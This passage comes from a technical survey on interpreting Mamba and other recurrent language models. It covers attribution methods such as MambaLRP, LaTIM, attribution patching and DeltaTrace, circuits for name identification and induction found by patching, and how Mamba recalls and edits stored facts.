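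An example with three tokens and a one-number state shows why the phrase "on that text" matters. Let B and C equal 1, let the inputs be 2, 1 and 3, and let the layer retain 0.5 of its state at the second token and 0.8 at the third. The state is 2 after the first token, 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 after the second, and 0.8 × 2 + 3 = 4.6 after the third. Since C is 1, the final output is also 4.6, and the weights attribute 0.8 of it to the first token (2 × 0.5 × 0.8), 0.8 to the second (1 × 0.8) and 3 to the third.

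If the second input is set to 0 with frozen coefficients, the output falls by 0.8. But Mamba computes its retention from the input, so this change might also raise retention at the second token from 0.5 to 0.9. The state after that token would then be 1.8 and the output would be 0.8 × 1.8 + 3 = 4.44, a fall of only 0.16. The second token had added 0.8 to the output through its write, but it had also erased part of what the first token left in the state, which reduced the output by 0.8 × (0.9 - 0.5) × 2 = 0.64.

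Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The second token's share of the output the layer produced is 0.8, while removing that token would reduce the output by 0.16. Claims about circuits usually concern this reduction.

The gap can be even wider when a token clears a channel without writing to it. The token contributes nothing to that channel, but without it, older content would survive. This can happen because Mamba computes the selection parameters from all channels together, as Ali and colleagues describe, and then runs each channel's recurrence separately.

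### Relevance that adds up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a model's output score over its inputs. It passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, while keeping the total the same, a condition called conservation. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapt LRP to Mamba. They start from a simpler rule, gradient times input, and look for the operations that violate conservation.

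The three-token example has such an operation, so its gradients depend on how retention varies with the second input. In Mamba, retention follows a sigmoid curve for a state entry with a decay rate of 1. If the curve runs from 0.9 at an input of 0 to 0.5 at an input of 1, its slope at 1 is -0.55. A small increase in the second input then adds to the write but erases slightly more of the first token's content, and the output falls at a rate of 0.08 per unit. If the other coefficients are constant, gradient times input gives 0.8, -0.08 and 3 for the three tokens, which add up to 3.72, while the output is 4.6.

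Rezaei Jafari and colleagues find that conservation fails in three parts of the Mamba block and repair each of them:

- SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. For an input of 2, the output is 1.76 but gradient times input is 2.18. The repair treats the sigmoid as a constant, so that the function acts as a multiplication by 0.88.
- In the selective recurrence, the gradient includes the response of A, B and C to the input. The repair treats all three as constants. In the example, this changes the second token's score from -0.08 to 0.8 and restores the total to 4.6.
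- The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the block's input. If they are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each branch and 12 in total. The repair gives half of the relevance to each branch.

The short convolution needs no special fix in language models. It is a weighted sum plus a constant bias, so each of the four tokens in its window receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum.

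Short derivations prove that the repaired operations conserve relevance. In a whole network, the total relevance still differs slightly from the output because the biases absorb some relevance that belongs to no token. More than one set of rules can conserve relevance. Treating one branch of the gate as a constant would conserve it too, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose between the two gate rules by experiment.

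For this they used a flipping test on Mamba models fine-tuned to classify texts. The test ranks tokens by relevance and removes them step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the predicted class's logit, and higher is better. On movie reviews, MambaLRP scored 1.157 with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. An earlier form of LRP without the Mamba repairs scored 0.820, and a gradient-weighted version of Ali and colleagues' matrices scored 0.341. Gradient times input scored -0.043, slightly worse than a random ranking. MambaLRP also scored highest on the other three text datasets and at all three model sizes.

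Removing one repair at a time in Mamba-130M shows how much each contributes on the movie reviews. The full method scored 1.978. Removing the SiLU repair lowered the score to 1.943, removing the gate repair lowered it to 1.721, and removing the recurrence repair lowered it to 0.577. With the alternative rule for the gate, the method scored 1.577.

Freezing the selection parameters helps a lot on the flipping test, which removes tokens, even though frozen coefficients gave the wrong loss in the example. These results are compatible because the test mostly measures whether a method ranks tokens correctly, and a method can do that while misjudging the size of their effects. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, and freezing the coefficients removes many of the paths through which noise enters. This is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the test doesn't isolate it.

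Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to study how far back in its context Mamba-130M uses information. They gave it 127 passages of up to 8,192 tokens and had it continue each one. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some came from much earlier. For example, when the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, the relevant tokens included earlier dates in a 5,775-token passage. Establishing that the model depended on those dates would require changing them and observing a different answer.

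### From one token to another

MambaLRP starts from an output score and traces it through the whole network. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, work on one block at a time and calculate how much each token contributes to the block's output at every later token. Their method, LaTIM, extends the unrolled matrix to the rest of the block:

1. It splits the convolution's output at each position into four parts, one for each token in the window.
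2. It applies SiLU to each part separately. This is an approximation, since SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs.
3. It multiplies each part by the recurrence's weight from the position where that part entered. A token appears in up to four convolution outputs and so reaches the state through up to four writes, which the method adds together.
4. It multiplies the result by the gate's value at the output token and applies the output projection.

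This gives a vector for each pair of tokens. The usual score is the vector's length. A variant, ALTI, measures how much subtracting the vector reduces the size of the output. ALTI-Logit follows contributions through all layers to the logit of the predicted token. Mamba-2 has an extra normalisation after the gate, which LaTIM treats as a fixed linear operation once the output is known.

The SiLU approximation is poor when parts cancel. For example, the SiLU of 3 + (-2) is 0.73, but the separate SiLUs of 3 and -2 add up to 2.62. Pitorro and Treviso also tried polynomial approximations, which had larger errors. In a Mamba-2 model with 48 layers, the average difference between the true and the reassembled output was 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third.

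One can avoid this error by removing the SiLU before the recurrence and training the model further. Pitorro and Treviso did this with a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, then fine-tuned it to translate German into English. The decomposition error was zero, and the COMET score for translation quality was 83.3, compared with 83.4 for the original design. Removing the SiLU makes the sum of contributions exact, but LaTIM still treats the selection parameters and the gate as fixed. In the three-token example, it would credit the second token with 0.8, as MambaLRP does. The two methods differ at the gate, where LaTIM assigns the whole contribution to the recurrent branch and MambaLRP assigns only half.

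Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on tasks where they knew in advance which tokens should matter. For copying, they trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens and checked whether each copied token's map pointed to its source. For translation, they compared the maps with reference alignments between German and English words. The table gives average precision for copying (higher is better) and alignment error rate for translation with a 370-million-parameter Mamba (lower is better).

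| Method | Copying, Mamba | Copying, Mamba-2 | Alignment error, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled matrix (Ali and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Unrolled matrix weighted by gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

These results support LaTIM as a refinement of the unrolled matrix, particularly for Mamba-2. The comparison with MambaLRP is less clear. The copying maps come from the one layer where copying happens, whereas MambaLRP scores the whole network. The alignment comparison uses the best layer for each layer-wise method, and the LaTIM variant that covers all layers did much worse than MambaLRP.

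The reference answers are also assumptions about what the model does. A translation model may use words that no human would align. In the copying task, the models used tokens slightly to one side of the source token, so Pitorro and Treviso also counted the neighbouring positions as correct. None of these scores involves changing a token and measuring the effect.

LaTIM was more convincing as a source of hypotheses. Pitorro and Treviso gave Mamba-2 models texts that paired several keys with numbers, then asked for one key's number. In one text, the 370-million-parameter model returned the first key's number instead of the requested one, and its LaTIM map showed more weight on the first key. They then measured accuracy on 1,000 texts with two keys. The 370-million-parameter model was right 65.4% of the time when the requested key came first and 47.3% when it came second. For the 1.4-billion-parameter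 model, the figures were 81.7% and 43.6%. These figures establish a bias towards the first key without relying on LaTIM, though they don't show which layers cause it.

### Gradient estimates for edges

Circuit searches need scores for components and the edges between them, which attribution patching provides. Let m be the score for the task, such as the logit difference, and let u_j be the input of block j. Patching the edge from block i to block j changes u_j by δ = o_i' - o_i, where o_i is block i's output on the original prompt and o_i' its output on the changed prompt. A Taylor expansion gives

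m(u_j + δ) = m(u_j) + δ · ∇m(u_j) + ½ δᵀHδ + ...

Keeping only the linear term gives the estimate

effect of edge i → j ≈ (o_i' - o_i) · ∇m(u_j)

This estimate is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input, summed over tokens. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned this estimate into a search method by ranking edges by its absolute value and keeping the highest. The method is fast because the change depends only on the sender and the gradient only on the receiver, so one run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

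The formula doesn't depend on attention, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso applied it to Mamba. The backward pass runs through the selection parameters as well as the state, so the estimate, unlike those from MambaLRP and LaTIM, includes how the retention factors respond to a patch. But it captures this response accurately only for very small changes, and a patch is usually large.

Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against exact patching in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true effects. On two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates still recovered published circuits better than a search with exact patches. They also note that the estimate fails completely if m measures how far the patched output is from the original output. This distance is at its minimum in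 the unpatched run, so all gradients, and therefore all edge scores, are zero.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient along the path from the original input to the patched one:

effect of edge i → j = δ · (average of ∇m(u_j + αδ) for α from 0 to 1)

This equation is exact when the score is smooth and only one edge is patched, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers average over a few values of α. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso consider five to ten enough in most cases. To save time, they also apply all patches partially in the same run. Each gradient is then computed with every other edge partially patched too, so the result may no longer equal the effect of patching one edge alone.

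### Where a single gradient goes wrong

In the three-token example, changing the second input from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.16. The gradient with respect to that input was -0.08, so multiplying it by the change of -1 predicts a rise of 0.08 instead. The average gradient at five evenly spaced points from 1 to 0 predicts a fall of 0.17.

A gate that is almost fully open or closed produces larger errors. For example, a sigmoid gate with an input of -6 has a value and slope of about 0.002. A patch that moves the input to 2 opens the gate to 0.88, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.02. A component that opens a closed gate can therefore receive a score close to zero. Mamba's retention factors also flatten near their limits, since they lie between 0 and 1.

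Products of many retention factors are a second source of error. The gradient along the state is the product of the retention factors between write and read. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the same behaviour in the LSTM, an older gated recurrent network, where gradients pass almost undiminished if the forget gates are close to one. A small product isn't necessarily an error. If the layer retains 90% of its state at each of 50 tokens, only 0.5% of an early write remains, so the gradient for a change to that write should be small.

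The gradient estimate fails when the patch changes retention at many tokens. If the patch raises retention from 0.90 to 0.99 at all 50 tokens, the share of the early write that survives rises from 0.005 to 0.605, an increase of 0.60. The gradient at the original values predicts an increase of only 0.026, about 23 times too small. With the prompts reversed, retention falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and the gradient predicts a decrease of 2.75, which is impossible because the surviving share starts at 0.605. An edge can therefore look negligible or dominant depending on which prompt is treated as the original. Integrated gradients also converge slowly here. For the rise in retention, averaging over five points gives an estimate of 0.81 and averaging over ten gives 0.69, compared with the true increase of 0.60.

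These calculations show that such errors can occur, but not that they are common in trained models. One patch may rarely change retention at 50 tokens in a row, though this is plausible in deep models, where a change in an early block can alter the selection parameters of later blocks throughout the rest of the text. Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching only in a transformer, so the errors they found don't show how large the problem is in Mamba.

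### Slopes between two runs

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by calculating slopes between two actual runs. In the reference run, they replace a chosen set of prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token and keep the model's response the same. They aim to explain the difference in the response's log-probability between the original and reference runs.

The method passes this difference backwards through the network. For a function of one number, it divides the change in output by the change in input. In the three-token example, retention is 0.5 in the original run and 0.9 in the reference run, while the second input is 1 and 0, so the slope is -0.4. For a product of two numbers a and b that both change, the method uses

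change in ab = (mean of a) × (change in b) + (mean of b) × (change in a)

Gated DeltaNet's recurrence multiplies keys, values, queries, the retention gate and the write gate over many tokens. Liang and colleagues expand the change in this recurrence in two ways and average the results. For a product of two factors, a and b, the first expansion multiplies the change in a by b's original value and the change in b by a's reference value. The second swaps the original and reference values. Averaging them splits the part of the change that comes from a and b changing together equally between the two factors. The gates are treated as factors too, so they are not frozen.

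The token scores provably add up to the measured difference because every local rule reproduces its own change exactly. In the example, if only the second token changes, its score is 0.8 × (1 - 0.4 × 2) = 0.16, which is the correct loss.

The proof covers the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. If the reference run sets the first two inputs to 0, the output falls by 1.6, and the same rules assign 1.12 to the first token and 0.48 to the second. The second token's score triples even though the original run is the same, because the scores depend on which tokens change together and on the decision to split joint effects equally.

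Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks and compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method for attributing long responses. When they deleted tokens in order of their scores, the response's probability fell faster with DeltaTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks. On 48 questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace's highest-ranked sentences contained all the supporting facts in 95.83% of cases, compared with 58.33% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace did worse on the deletion test when the prompt asked for several keys.

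The deletion test uses the same end-of-sequence token as DeltaTrace's reference run, which probably favours DeltaTrace. FlashTrace also differs from DeltaTrace in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the gap in their results comes from including the gates. DeltaTrace scores tokens, but its backward pass also produces a slope for each internal activation. Multiplying these slopes by changes in a block's output could score edges in a hybrid model without relying on a single gradient, although the resulting circuits would still have to be checked by ablation.

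## Circuits found by ablating and patching components

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines how an LSTM makes verbs agree with their subjects. Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each of the model's 1,300 hidden units in turn and found two that mattered far more than the others. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", the intact model preferred the right verb form 92.0% of the time, and zeroing unit 776 lowered this to 48.0%. Zeroing unit 988 had a similar effect when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun, lowering accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. In easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", no single unit was essential, apparently because other units also carry grammatical number over short distances. A third unit, which tracks whether the sentence is still inside an embedded phrase,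 connects strongly to the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main findings in models trained from other random seeds.

Comparable work on Mamba began in 2024 with two studies, one on indirect object identification (IOI) and one on induction. Both patch whole layers and the parts inside them, which are much larger than single units, and each traces its circuit in a single trained model.

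### The layers that the task needs

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso presented their IOI study at an ICML workshop in 2024. They chose mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did well on the task, getting about 96% of their prompts right. Their prompts used three names, like the one about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, because prompts with only two were so easy that the results were misleading. For the changed prompts, they either replaced the answer with a new name or changed which two names recur. They number the model's 48 layers, each a single Mamba block, from 0 to 47.

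The first experiment was a resample ablation of each layer at each token. It replaced the layer's input with its value on the changed prompt but left the residual stream unpatched for other layers. Patching layers 0 and 39 moved the normalised logit difference furthest towards the changed prompt.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. Layers 0 and 39 were again indispensable, but the researchers could discard about half of the layers with little effect by repeatedly removing the one whose absence reduced accuracy least. The same procedure worked on the transformer GPT-2, so this tolerance is not unique to Mamba.

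To find the layers that have to move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a greedy search:

1. They fed every layer's convolution, and through it the recurrence, with values from the changed prompt at all tokens.
2. They restored the original values in whichever layer improved accuracy most.
3. They repeated step 2 until accuracy reached about 90%.

They ran this search separately for each combination of prompt template and type of change. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and the search always picked layer 39 first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly processes each token without moving information between tokens.

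A greedy search finds one sufficient set of layers, which need not be the smallest or the only one. The patch also removes more than the exchange between tokens. It corrupts the convolution's input at the current token too, so only the gate still receives the layer's original input directly. A layer could therefore enter the set because the task depends on how that layer processes the current token. The result for layer 0 is more convincing than the one for layer 15, because the model usually still performed the task even though the patch on layer 0 removed more than intended.

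### How names enter the state of layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then looked inside layer 39. They compared what each token writes to the state with the state at later tokens, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The writes that persisted came one token after each name. For example, in the prompt about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, the write for "Lucas" would come at the word "and".

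An earlier layer might already have copied "Lucas" to the position of "and", or the convolution in layer 39 might do so. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately patched the convolution's term for each token in its window. If an earlier layer had copied the name, the term for the current token should matter at "and". If layer 39 does it, the term for the preceding token should matter. The results suggested that layer 39 copies the name.

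In mamba-370m, the convolution's weight for the token three places back is always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. The convolution therefore reaches back two tokens instead of the three its design allows, so six successive blocks cover 12 tokens instead of 18.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested how layer 39 represents names by editing those representations. They recorded the input to the layer's recurrence one token after each name and averaged it over 50 to 100 prompts, separately for each name in each of the five positions. They then edited this input by subtracting the average for the name in the prompt and adding the average for another name. In more than 95% of cases, the model gave the new name a higher logit than the original one. Replacing the input with the new name's average also worked, but less well.

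Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the recurrence stores names linearly, with each name corresponding to a direction that one can add or subtract. The experiment supports this for the input to the recurrence, but it is weaker evidence about the state. Adding a vector to the input also changes the step size and the write coefficients, so the write does not change by a fixed amount for each name. The measure of success is also fairly lenient, since it only compares two names.

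Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable. For instance, the average for "John" as the first name could replace the third name. This could mean that the circuit doesn't record the order of these names, or that other parts of the model correct a wrong position. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Averages from the fourth and fifth positions, where names occur for the second time, were much less compatible with those from the first three. The convolution in layer 39 cannot cause this difference, because the word "and" precedes both the third and fifth names and the convolution's window is too short to tell them apart. An earlier layer must have distinguished the second mention using information passed from another token. The greedy search results make layer 15 an obvious candidate, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test it.

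They also patched the state of layer 39 at each token. This had an effect from one token after the changed name until the end of the prompt, so the state carries the name over that whole span. Patching the layer's output had an effect only at the last token.

Together these experiments suggest that the name "Lucas" reaches layer 39 at its own position and that the convolution moves it one token later. The recurrence then appears to write it to the state, which holds it until the last token, where the layer adds information about the answer to the residual stream. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes the transformer circuit for the same task, in which attention heads called name movers attend from the last token to the names and copy the right one. Layer 39 seems to do a similar job in Mamba, except that it has to store the names in advance.

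### A circuit of edges

To build a circuit, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso scored edges with attribution patching and integrated gradients. With the same symbols as in the attribution formula above, a partial patch of strength α should be

patched u_j = u_j + α (o_i' - o_i)

The paper prints this formula with a wrong sign, so it subtracts α times the sum of the two outputs. At α = 1, it would subtract both outputs, whereas the paper's formula for a full patch subtracts the original output and adds the changed one. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method from the text will need to correct it.

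Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ranked the edges by score and searched for the smallest number that gave at least 85% accuracy. They then split each layer into its convolution terms, its recurrence and its gate, and pruned the graph further with exact patches. The resulting circuit answered 88% of held-out prompts correctly and had an average normalised logit difference of 0.84. Accuracy rose during pruning because most of the removed edges had been hurting performance. Because this patching is resample ablation, 0.84 also estimates the circuit's faithfulness.

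These scores are good, although the full model's accuracy of 96% is eight points higher. They would be stronger evidence if Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had included two of the usual controls, reporting scores for random circuits of the same size and testing whether the circuit is complete. All their prompts also follow four similar templates with three names, and transformer circuits often fail on more varied prompts.

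An ordinary edge score adds up the effects at all tokens, which hides where in the prompt a connection matters. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore also scored each edge separately at each token. The circuit they built from these scores reached 85.2% accuracy and a normalised logit difference of 0.877. When they removed every connection leaving layer 39 except those at the last token, accuracy fell only to 83.8% and the logit difference to 0.873. This agrees with the results of patching the layer's output.

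The circuit is sparse as a share of the whole graph but has a great many edges. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the 1,225 possible edges give 24,500 combinations of edge and token. The lists in the paper's appendix show that nearly every early layer remains connected:

| Connections at the five names | Possible | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to any layer | 240 | 165 |
| Layer 0 to any later layer | 235 | 159 |
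| Layers 0 to 38 to layer 39 | 195 | 184 |

These total about 500 connections, roughly 2% of all combinations, not counting any connections among the other layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that early layers enrich the representation of each name in place. The graph fits this idea, but it would look much the same if each layer just added a small, partly redundant contribution. Their removal experiment gives some support to redundancy, since the model could do without about half of its layers.

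The rest of the graph becomes readable once the embedding, layer 0 and layer 39 are hidden. Several early layers, such as 3 and 9, receive the names only from the embedding or layer 0 and send them only to layer 39. Layers 28, 31, 32, 33 and 34 form a more complicated group. For example, layer 32 receives information at the fourth name from layers 28 and 30 and passes it to layer 34, which sends information to layer 39 at the "and" after the fourth name. This would fit a mechanism that processes the repeated names, but that is only an interpretation of the graph.

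The experiments therefore don't show where the model determines which name does not recur, which is the central step of the task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also leave open what information layers before 39 exchange between tokens, how the layers after 39 turn its output into a prediction, and why names enter the state one token late. The circuit is partial, as they acknowledge, and shows where the information about names is located much better than it explains how the model chooses between them.

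### Induction in mamba-130m

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), who are not the Wang and colleagues who described the IOI circuit in GPT-2, found a similar delay in a different task. Their paper, *Towards Universality*, mainly compares the features of Mamba and a transformer, but it also traces induction in the 24-layer mamba-130m. In its prompts, the second A comes 8 to 128 tokens after the first, and the model should again predict B.

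Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the researcher replaces one activation, lets the change spread only along selected paths and holds everything else at its original value. They worked backwards from the prediction in three steps by patching the source of each effect they found.

Wang and colleagues began with the state just before the second A, because it contains whatever the layer has stored about the first pair. They replaced the state in one layer at a time with the state from a prompt in which another token, B', followed the first A. Patching layer 17 had by far the largest effect, lowering the logit of B by 8 to 10 points at every distance. Layer 20 had the second-largest effect on short prompts, with a drop of about 2 at a distance of 8 tokens. At distances of 64 and 128 tokens, patching layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2, more than patching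 layer 20 did, although Wang and colleagues treat the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant.

Second, they looked for the token that writes this information to layer 17. Patching the recurrence's input had almost no effect at B but a very large effect at the next token. Finally, they patched the convolution's inputs to see what it combines at that token. Both A and B mattered, each at its own position. The table shows the range of average effects across the five distances.

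| What Wang and colleagues patched in layer 17 | Position | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| State | Just before the second A | -8.09 to -10.16 |
| Recurrence input | B | -0.01 to 0 |
| Recurrence input | One token after B | -9.13 to -16.84 |
| Recurrence input | Two tokens after B | -0.33 to +0.52 |
| Convolution input, with B changed | B | -9.11 to -15.17 |
| Convolution input, with A changed | First A | -8.27 to -11.35 |

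The convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and the recurrence writes the result to the state. In "Harry Potter went", for example, the layer stores the link between "Harry" and "Potter" at "went".

The pattern is clear and holds over a range of distances, but the sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. At a distance of 32 tokens, patching the recurrence's input at a single token lowered the logit by 16.84, while patching the whole state lowered it by only 8.73. One would expect similar numbers, because the state holds what that input wrote. The experiments used different random prompts and may have let the changes spread along different paths, so comparing numbers within each step is safer than comparing them between steps.

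These patches show that each part of the route is necessary. Wang and colleagues did not ablate everything outside the route, so they don't know how much of the model's performance the route alone preserves. They also did not test how the second A selects the right pair from the state. They describe the layer as using A as a key, which a recurrent layer could do, but their evidence concerns what the layer writes.

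A later paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), reports a bottleneck at layer 20 of mamba-130m. The researchers located it from a spike in a measure of how evenly a layer's computation spreads over its parameters, then looked for activations that vary strongly across texts and whose removal harms prediction. Multiplying the selected activations by 2 or 5 improved performance on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27% across seven models. The study does not replicate either circuit. It also selects 668 of 768 subspaces, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck. Both studies of mamba-130m single out layer 20, but this may be a coincidence.

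### Comparison with the transformer circuit

Transformers usually perform induction (predicting B after the second A in "A B … A") with two attention heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about A to the position of B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A uses this information to find B and copy it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one attention layer is not enough because nothing at B initially connects it with the second A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these two heads are sufficient for the behaviour in a small model with two attention layers.

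Mamba uses a similar two-step process. The convolution takes the place of the previous-token head by combining neighbouring tokens, and the recurrence takes the place of the induction head by carrying the pair to the second A. Both steps fit into a single layer because the convolution comes before the recurrence in every Mamba block.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm. This describes the main steps fairly, but the circuits differ in timing, since Mamba must store the pair before it is clear whether A will return. Wang and colleagues based the similarity on a comparison of the two circuit diagrams, and they say they have not measured it with automated tools.

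### Why the information arrives one token late

In both studies, information about a token reaches the relevant layer at that token's own position but enters the state at the next one. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. When they replaced both names in an IOI prompt for mamba-130m, the effect again appeared one token after each name. The finding covers two tasks and two model sizes, but both models belong to the same family and learned from the same text collection, the Pile, so the delay could in principle be a quirk of their training.

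Evidence from other Mamba models makes this less likely. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models from scratch on artificial sequences of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3", followed by a key whose value the model had to supply. In nine models, the convolution in the first layer carried information about a key past its value to the next key, so information about "A" would skip the "2" and arrive at "C". Only one model moved the key to its value, and it did so in the second layer. The delay can arise without natural language or the training data of the larger models, though these are still Mamba models.

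The task doesn't require a delay. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) constructed a simplified one-layer Mamba that recalls values without one. Its convolution covers two tokens, so at each value the layer takes the key from the preceding token and writes the pair immediately. Arora and colleagues also found that trained Mamba models could learn recall once the convolution covered two tokens. At the token after the value, a window that short no longer includes the key, so a single layer has to join the key and value at the value itself.

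Neither of the 2024 studies explains the delay. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that when a name has several tokens, the write still comes after the first token rather than after the last. This counts against the idea that the delay serves to detect whether a name continues, though they inferred it from cosine similarity, which is weaker evidence than their patches. The delay might instead help to combine neighbouring tokens. In mamba-370m, the token after B is the last position at which the convolution can still reach A. This might explain the delay in induction, where the layer has to join A and B, but not in IOI, where the layer could write the name without combining it with another token.

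Whatever causes the delay, it could lead a researcher who patches only the write at a name's own position to conclude wrongly that the state does not store the name. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, that patch would have changed the logit by at most 0.01, while the same patch one token later changed it by 9 to 17. Experiments on single writes should therefore also cover the tokens that follow. The same precaution is sensible with Gated DeltaNet, whose short convolution could produce a similar delay, although none of these experiments tested for one there.

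## How recurrent models store and retrieve facts and associations

In the circuits for indirect object identification and induction, the model retrieves information from the prompt. Language models also complete prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" with facts learned in training and stored in their weights. The recurrent state must then carry the subject's name, or whatever the model has recalled about it, to the end of the prompt. Researchers have studied both kinds of retrieval in pretrained models, and have also studied retrieval from the prompt in small models trained on artificial tasks.

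### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts through the 64 blocks of Mamba-2.8b. They changed the subject of each prompt, for example from Michael Jordan to Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. They then restored activations from the original run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned. Their score is like the normalised logit difference, but uses probabilities instead of logits.

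Restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, with the change at about layer 46. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, since an activation restored there late in the network already contains most of the original computation. The effect at the subject is more informative because it suggests that Mamba retrieves facts about Jordan as soon as it has processed his full name. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, has the same two sites, but the division between layers is less sharp.

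In transformers, feed-forward layers matter at the subject and attention layers matter at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found only half of this division in Mamba. The output of the convolution and recurrence had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in transformers, but no component had a strong effect only at the subject. The gate came closest, but its effect was weak.

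Sharma and colleagues argue that the output projection, the matrix that maps a block's result back to the residual stream, is critical at the subject. Part of their evidence is that restoring a block's whole output there had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring the recurrence's output and the gate separately. However, the block multiplies these two quantities. If both are 1 in the original run and 0 in the changed one, restoring either alone leaves the product at 0, while restoring both brings it to 1. The larger effect could therefore come from the multiplication, so it isn't necessarily evidence about the projection.

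### Editing a fact

If a particular matrix helps to recall a fact, changing that matrix should change the fact. Sharma and colleagues tested this with ROME, an editing method from research on transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model place Emmanuel Macron in charge of England, it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" as the key k.
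2. It searches by gradient descent for an output v that makes the model answer "England", while discouraging changes to unrelated answers.
3. It adds a rank-1 matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v.

The researchers edited three matrices in each Mamba block: the projection into the convolution and recurrence, the projection into the gate, and the output projection. Using 2,000 facts, they checked whether each edit worked on the original prompt, still worked when the prompt was reworded, and left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

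Edits to any of the three matrices could score well across a range of early and middle layers. Editing the output projection gave the best results overall. Edits to the gate projection failed abruptly at some middle layers, and early-layer edits to the projection into the recurrence did not generalize well to reworded prompts. For the gate and output projections, performance on reworded prompts fell after about layer 43, which roughly agrees with the patching results.

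An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, so a third answer could still have been the most probable. Since edits worked in many layers and in all three matrices, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Earlier research on transformers found that the best layers to edit are not always the ones that patching identifies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a linear map could replace the model's computation from subject to answer. They estimated a separate map from five examples for each of 26 relations, such as a company and its headquarters. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

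### Blocking a route that has no attention weight

Patching shows where information is at a given layer but not which token passed it on. In a transformer, setting the attention weight from one token to another to zero blocks the route between them. Mamba has no such weight, but unrolling its recurrence gives a term that carries the recurrence's input at one token to its output at a later one. Subtracting this term blocks the route through the state.

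Subtracting a token's direct term doesn't block the token completely, because the convolution also spreads traces of it over the next three writes. A nonlinearity follows the convolution, so these traces can't be subtracted exactly. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the direct term, the model could often still use the blocked token.

They therefore replaced the convolution's input at the chosen token with an average, which cuts that token off from all later ones. Doing this for the subject did the most damage in early layers, where the model presumably combines the parts of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it appears to send information about the subject to later tokens. Cutting off the tokens that express the relation, such as "professionally played", in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Because this intervention also changes what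 the tokens in between receive, it can't establish that information travels directly from the subject to the last token.

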